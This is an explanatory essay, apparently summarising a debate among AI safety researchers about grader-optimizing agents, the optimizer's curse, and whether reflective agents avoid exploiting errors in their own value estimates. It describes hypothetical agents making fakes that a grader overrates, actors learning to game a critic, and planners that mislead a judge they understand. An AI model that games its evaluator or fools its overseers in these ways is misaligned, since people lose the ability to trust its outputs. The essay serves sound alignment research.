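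In Turner's version, an agent cares about diamonds and can reflect, meaning it can predict where its own thinking will lead. It could spend the next hour improving its method for making diamonds or simulating hostile superintelligences. It predicts that if it ran the simulation, one of the superintelligences would persuade it that doing so was a wonderful plan, and it would end up with few diamonds. Since it wants diamonds, it works on its method instead.

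Turner has sketched part of such an agent as a short computer program. It starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes at a time, and accepts a change if it raises the predicted number of diamonds. It stops when it finds no further improvement. The program searches much more narrowly than one that considers every possible plan, and Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out. But it still changes its plan to raise the prediction, much as the gradient planners did in the maze, so its results depend on how accurate the predictions are along the way.

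### Selecting for errors without meaning to

A commenter on Turner's follow-up essay replied that an agent's ordinary search already selects for errors, so hostile superintelligences are not the main source of danger. Suppose the agent's measure of diamonds also counts "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make. When deciding what to think about next, the agent could simulate other superintelligences, study how to make diamonds, or study how to make liemonds. Being reflective, it rejects the simulation as dangerous. It then chooses to study liemonds because it can make far more of them, without ever trying to deceive itself.

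In the commenter's version, the agent's goal is diamonds plus liemonds, so inspecting the liemonds more closely would not lead it to stop making them. If its goal is diamonds and it mistakes liemonds for them, an inspection could reveal the mistake, and finding it would serve the agent's goal. But the agent needs a reason to inspect them, and it will keep making liemonds if they pass every test it thinks of.

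Turner accepts that the kind of agent he recommends can make serious mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagined that the hard-working child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would reduce distraction, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, and said he was claiming only that when such agents make mistakes, they "aren't seeking them out on purpose". Turner and Baker also stress that the optimizer's curse varies in severity. Someone choosing among three research projects might reject the best one because of a bad mood, but wouldn't expect that mistake to be fatal. They think an agent that considers mostly ordinary plans will make mostly small errors.

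That answer depends on where the plans come from. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that considering only two or three plans is not safe in itself, because an intelligent agent does not pick those plans at random. If some earlier process tries a million ideas and passes the best three to the agent, the agent has in effect searched all million.

Another exchange concerned agents that act from training instead of planning. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic estimates how good each situation is, and the actor learns from those estimates. One of Turner's defenders argued that the critic might value counterfeit money as highly as money earned by doing the task, but an actor that never came across counterfeiting during training would not pursue it, because it never learned to. An opponent replied that the critic's errors still affect what the actor learns. If the critic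 overvalues blue diamonds, the actor may learn to favor blueness and then paint its diamonds when it finds a bucket of blue paint.

Both could be right, since an actor may ignore an error it never encountered in training and exploit one that its training rewarded. The defender's argument also applies much less to an agent that plans by searching, because a planner can arrive at counterfeiting without having tried it before. On the Wall task, many plans stopped working as the search went on, even though the planners did not have self-deception as a goal.

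The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent does whatever it evaluates most highly, which is almost a tautology. The second, much stronger claim is that an agent wants high evaluations for their own sake, like a hedonist who thinks about how to have pleasant thoughts. Turner agreed with the distinction and objected only to building agents of the hedonist kind.

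The optimizer's curse affects both an agent that wants diamonds and one that wants a high estimate. If the first discovers that its estimate overrates fakes, it has a reason to correct the estimate. The second has a reason to leave the error alone and make more fakes.

### Impure diamonds

Shah argued that even an agent that cares about diamonds will end up testing the limits of its concept of a diamond. Suppose it runs fleets of diamond factories and finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. At that scale, an efficiency gain of 0.001% is worth a lot, so the agent has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Shah suggested that its search for efficiency is in effect a search for errors in that concept, and that the agent has to work to defend against them.

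Turner answered that such plans exist and the agent could stumble on one, but that it wants to avoid mistakes, whereas an agent that wants high evaluations looks for mistakes. Another participant suggested that the agent might look for efficiency gains that do not raise the question of purity. Or it might accept 99.9% purity, but only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower that threshold. The participant guessed, with low confidence, that the agent would end up accepting about as much impurity as its original concept allowed.

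Such caution helps only to the extent that the agent judges its own uncertainty accurately. Suppose the agent is certain that its present product is diamond, and a new process would increase output by 0.001%. The change is worth making only if the agent is more than 99.999% sure that the new product is also diamond. If it overestimates that probability by 0.01 percentage points, the error is ten times as large as the gain. An agent that considers thousands of small changes and adopts those with the highest expected output will tend to choose ones about which it is overconfident.

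Shah also questioned whether the ability to reflect favors one kind of agent over the other. Turner had described Bill, a man whose only wish is to believe that he has acquired diamonds. Shah replied that Bill could also be careful, and might study neuroscience and consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, in case the person who ended up feeling successful was no longer him. Bill can reflect on errors in pursuing his goal as well as anyone else can, even though that goal is useless to anyone who wants diamonds.

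### Imperfect values and better graders

Shah argued that producing an agent that cares about diamonds can go wrong in the same ways as building a grader. A designer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward the agent for putting the picture in front of a camera, and the agent could come to value pictures of diamonds. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. The mother in the story might accidentally raise a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

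Turner replied that values, unlike a grader, do not have to be perfect. On this view, a value is a collection of influences on decisions. A person who likes candy might grab it on sight, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If the person didn't salivate, they would still like candy. Turner also argued that a person fanatical about pink diamonds and a person fanatical about white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an agent that maximized evaluations of diamonds would not.

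Shah answered that the danger comes from adding a wrong influence, not from losing a right one. An agent that is drawn to pictures of diamonds will use all its intelligence to get pictures. Turner's example shows that some differences between values are harmless, but not that training would produce only harmless ones.

Byrnes compared an agent that values diamonds directly with one that maximizes a grader's score. The first will pursue diamonds as it understands them, and the second will pursue diamonds as the grader understands them. Either understanding may differ from the programmer's, so the programmer may see either agent as exploiting a loophole. The agent that values diamonds, however, will think it has found a brilliant way to make more of them.

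This part of the dispute is mostly about wrong goals. Turner's preferred agent has a clear advantage if designers have given it exactly the right goal, because it will use any evidence of an error to improve its estimate. Shah and Byrnes mainly doubt that designers can assume the right goal on one side of the comparison and not on the other.

Byrnes also suggested that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that are never updated, look only at a plan's results, and face an enormous range of strange plans. A grader could also consider whether a plan seemed suspicious. If it compared each plan with a billion known patterns, it could lose a few of them and work as well as before, just as a person can lose one habit and still like candy. After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that the objection applies only when the agent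 optimizes mainly or solely for the grader's output.

Shah thinks an agent that maximizes a grader's output could still be safe if the grader were good enough that the agent could not exploit its remaining errors. Such a grader would have access to all the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the agent's entire training history, instead of only the finished plan. It could also reject any plan that would make the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

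Turner and Baker had already considered improving the actor and grader together, and rejected it. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but they argue that this no longer holds when the inventor knows how the judge works and is trying to mislead it. Turner also warned against adding more graders, since that doesn't change the actor's motive. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone can build a grader with no errors that its actor could find, which is an empirical question.

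### What reflection can catch

Reflection can help an agent avoid errors it suspects. If a plan relies on an unfamiliar kind of evidence, the agent can investigate further or choose a plan it understands better. If it knows that its estimates become unreliable when it considers strange plans, it can consider fewer of them. For example, Turner's agent declines to simulate hostile superintelligences because it can tell in advance that doing so would damage its judgment.

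An agent cannot avoid errors it has no sign of. If a planner on the Wall task had reflected by consulting its own world model, it would have predicted that its plans would reach the goal and had no reason to stop. The round-trip check helped because it brought in a second network. Reflection is therefore most useful when the agent has a second source of evidence with different errors.

Even very good reflection only delays the problem if the search keeps widening. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans an agent could consider is worthless but has a higher estimate than any sound plan. Suppose also that the agent recognizes 99% of these plans and rejects them, and never rejects a sound plan by mistake. If it considers plans at random and takes the best-looking one left, these are its chances of picking a worthless plan:

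| Plans considered | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Reflection lets this agent consider 100 times as many plans at the same risk. A reflective agent could also decide to stop at 10,000 plans, which would be sensible if it knew how often it missed a bad one.

An agent that sees how its plans turn out can estimate how much it exploits errors in its own estimates by tracking how far outcomes fall short of its predictions, though a rare error may not show up until it has done damage. An agent pursuing indirect normativity or QACI cannot do this, because it never learns the true value of anything it has done. It would have to decide how widely to search based on an estimate of its own reliability, which it could not check either.
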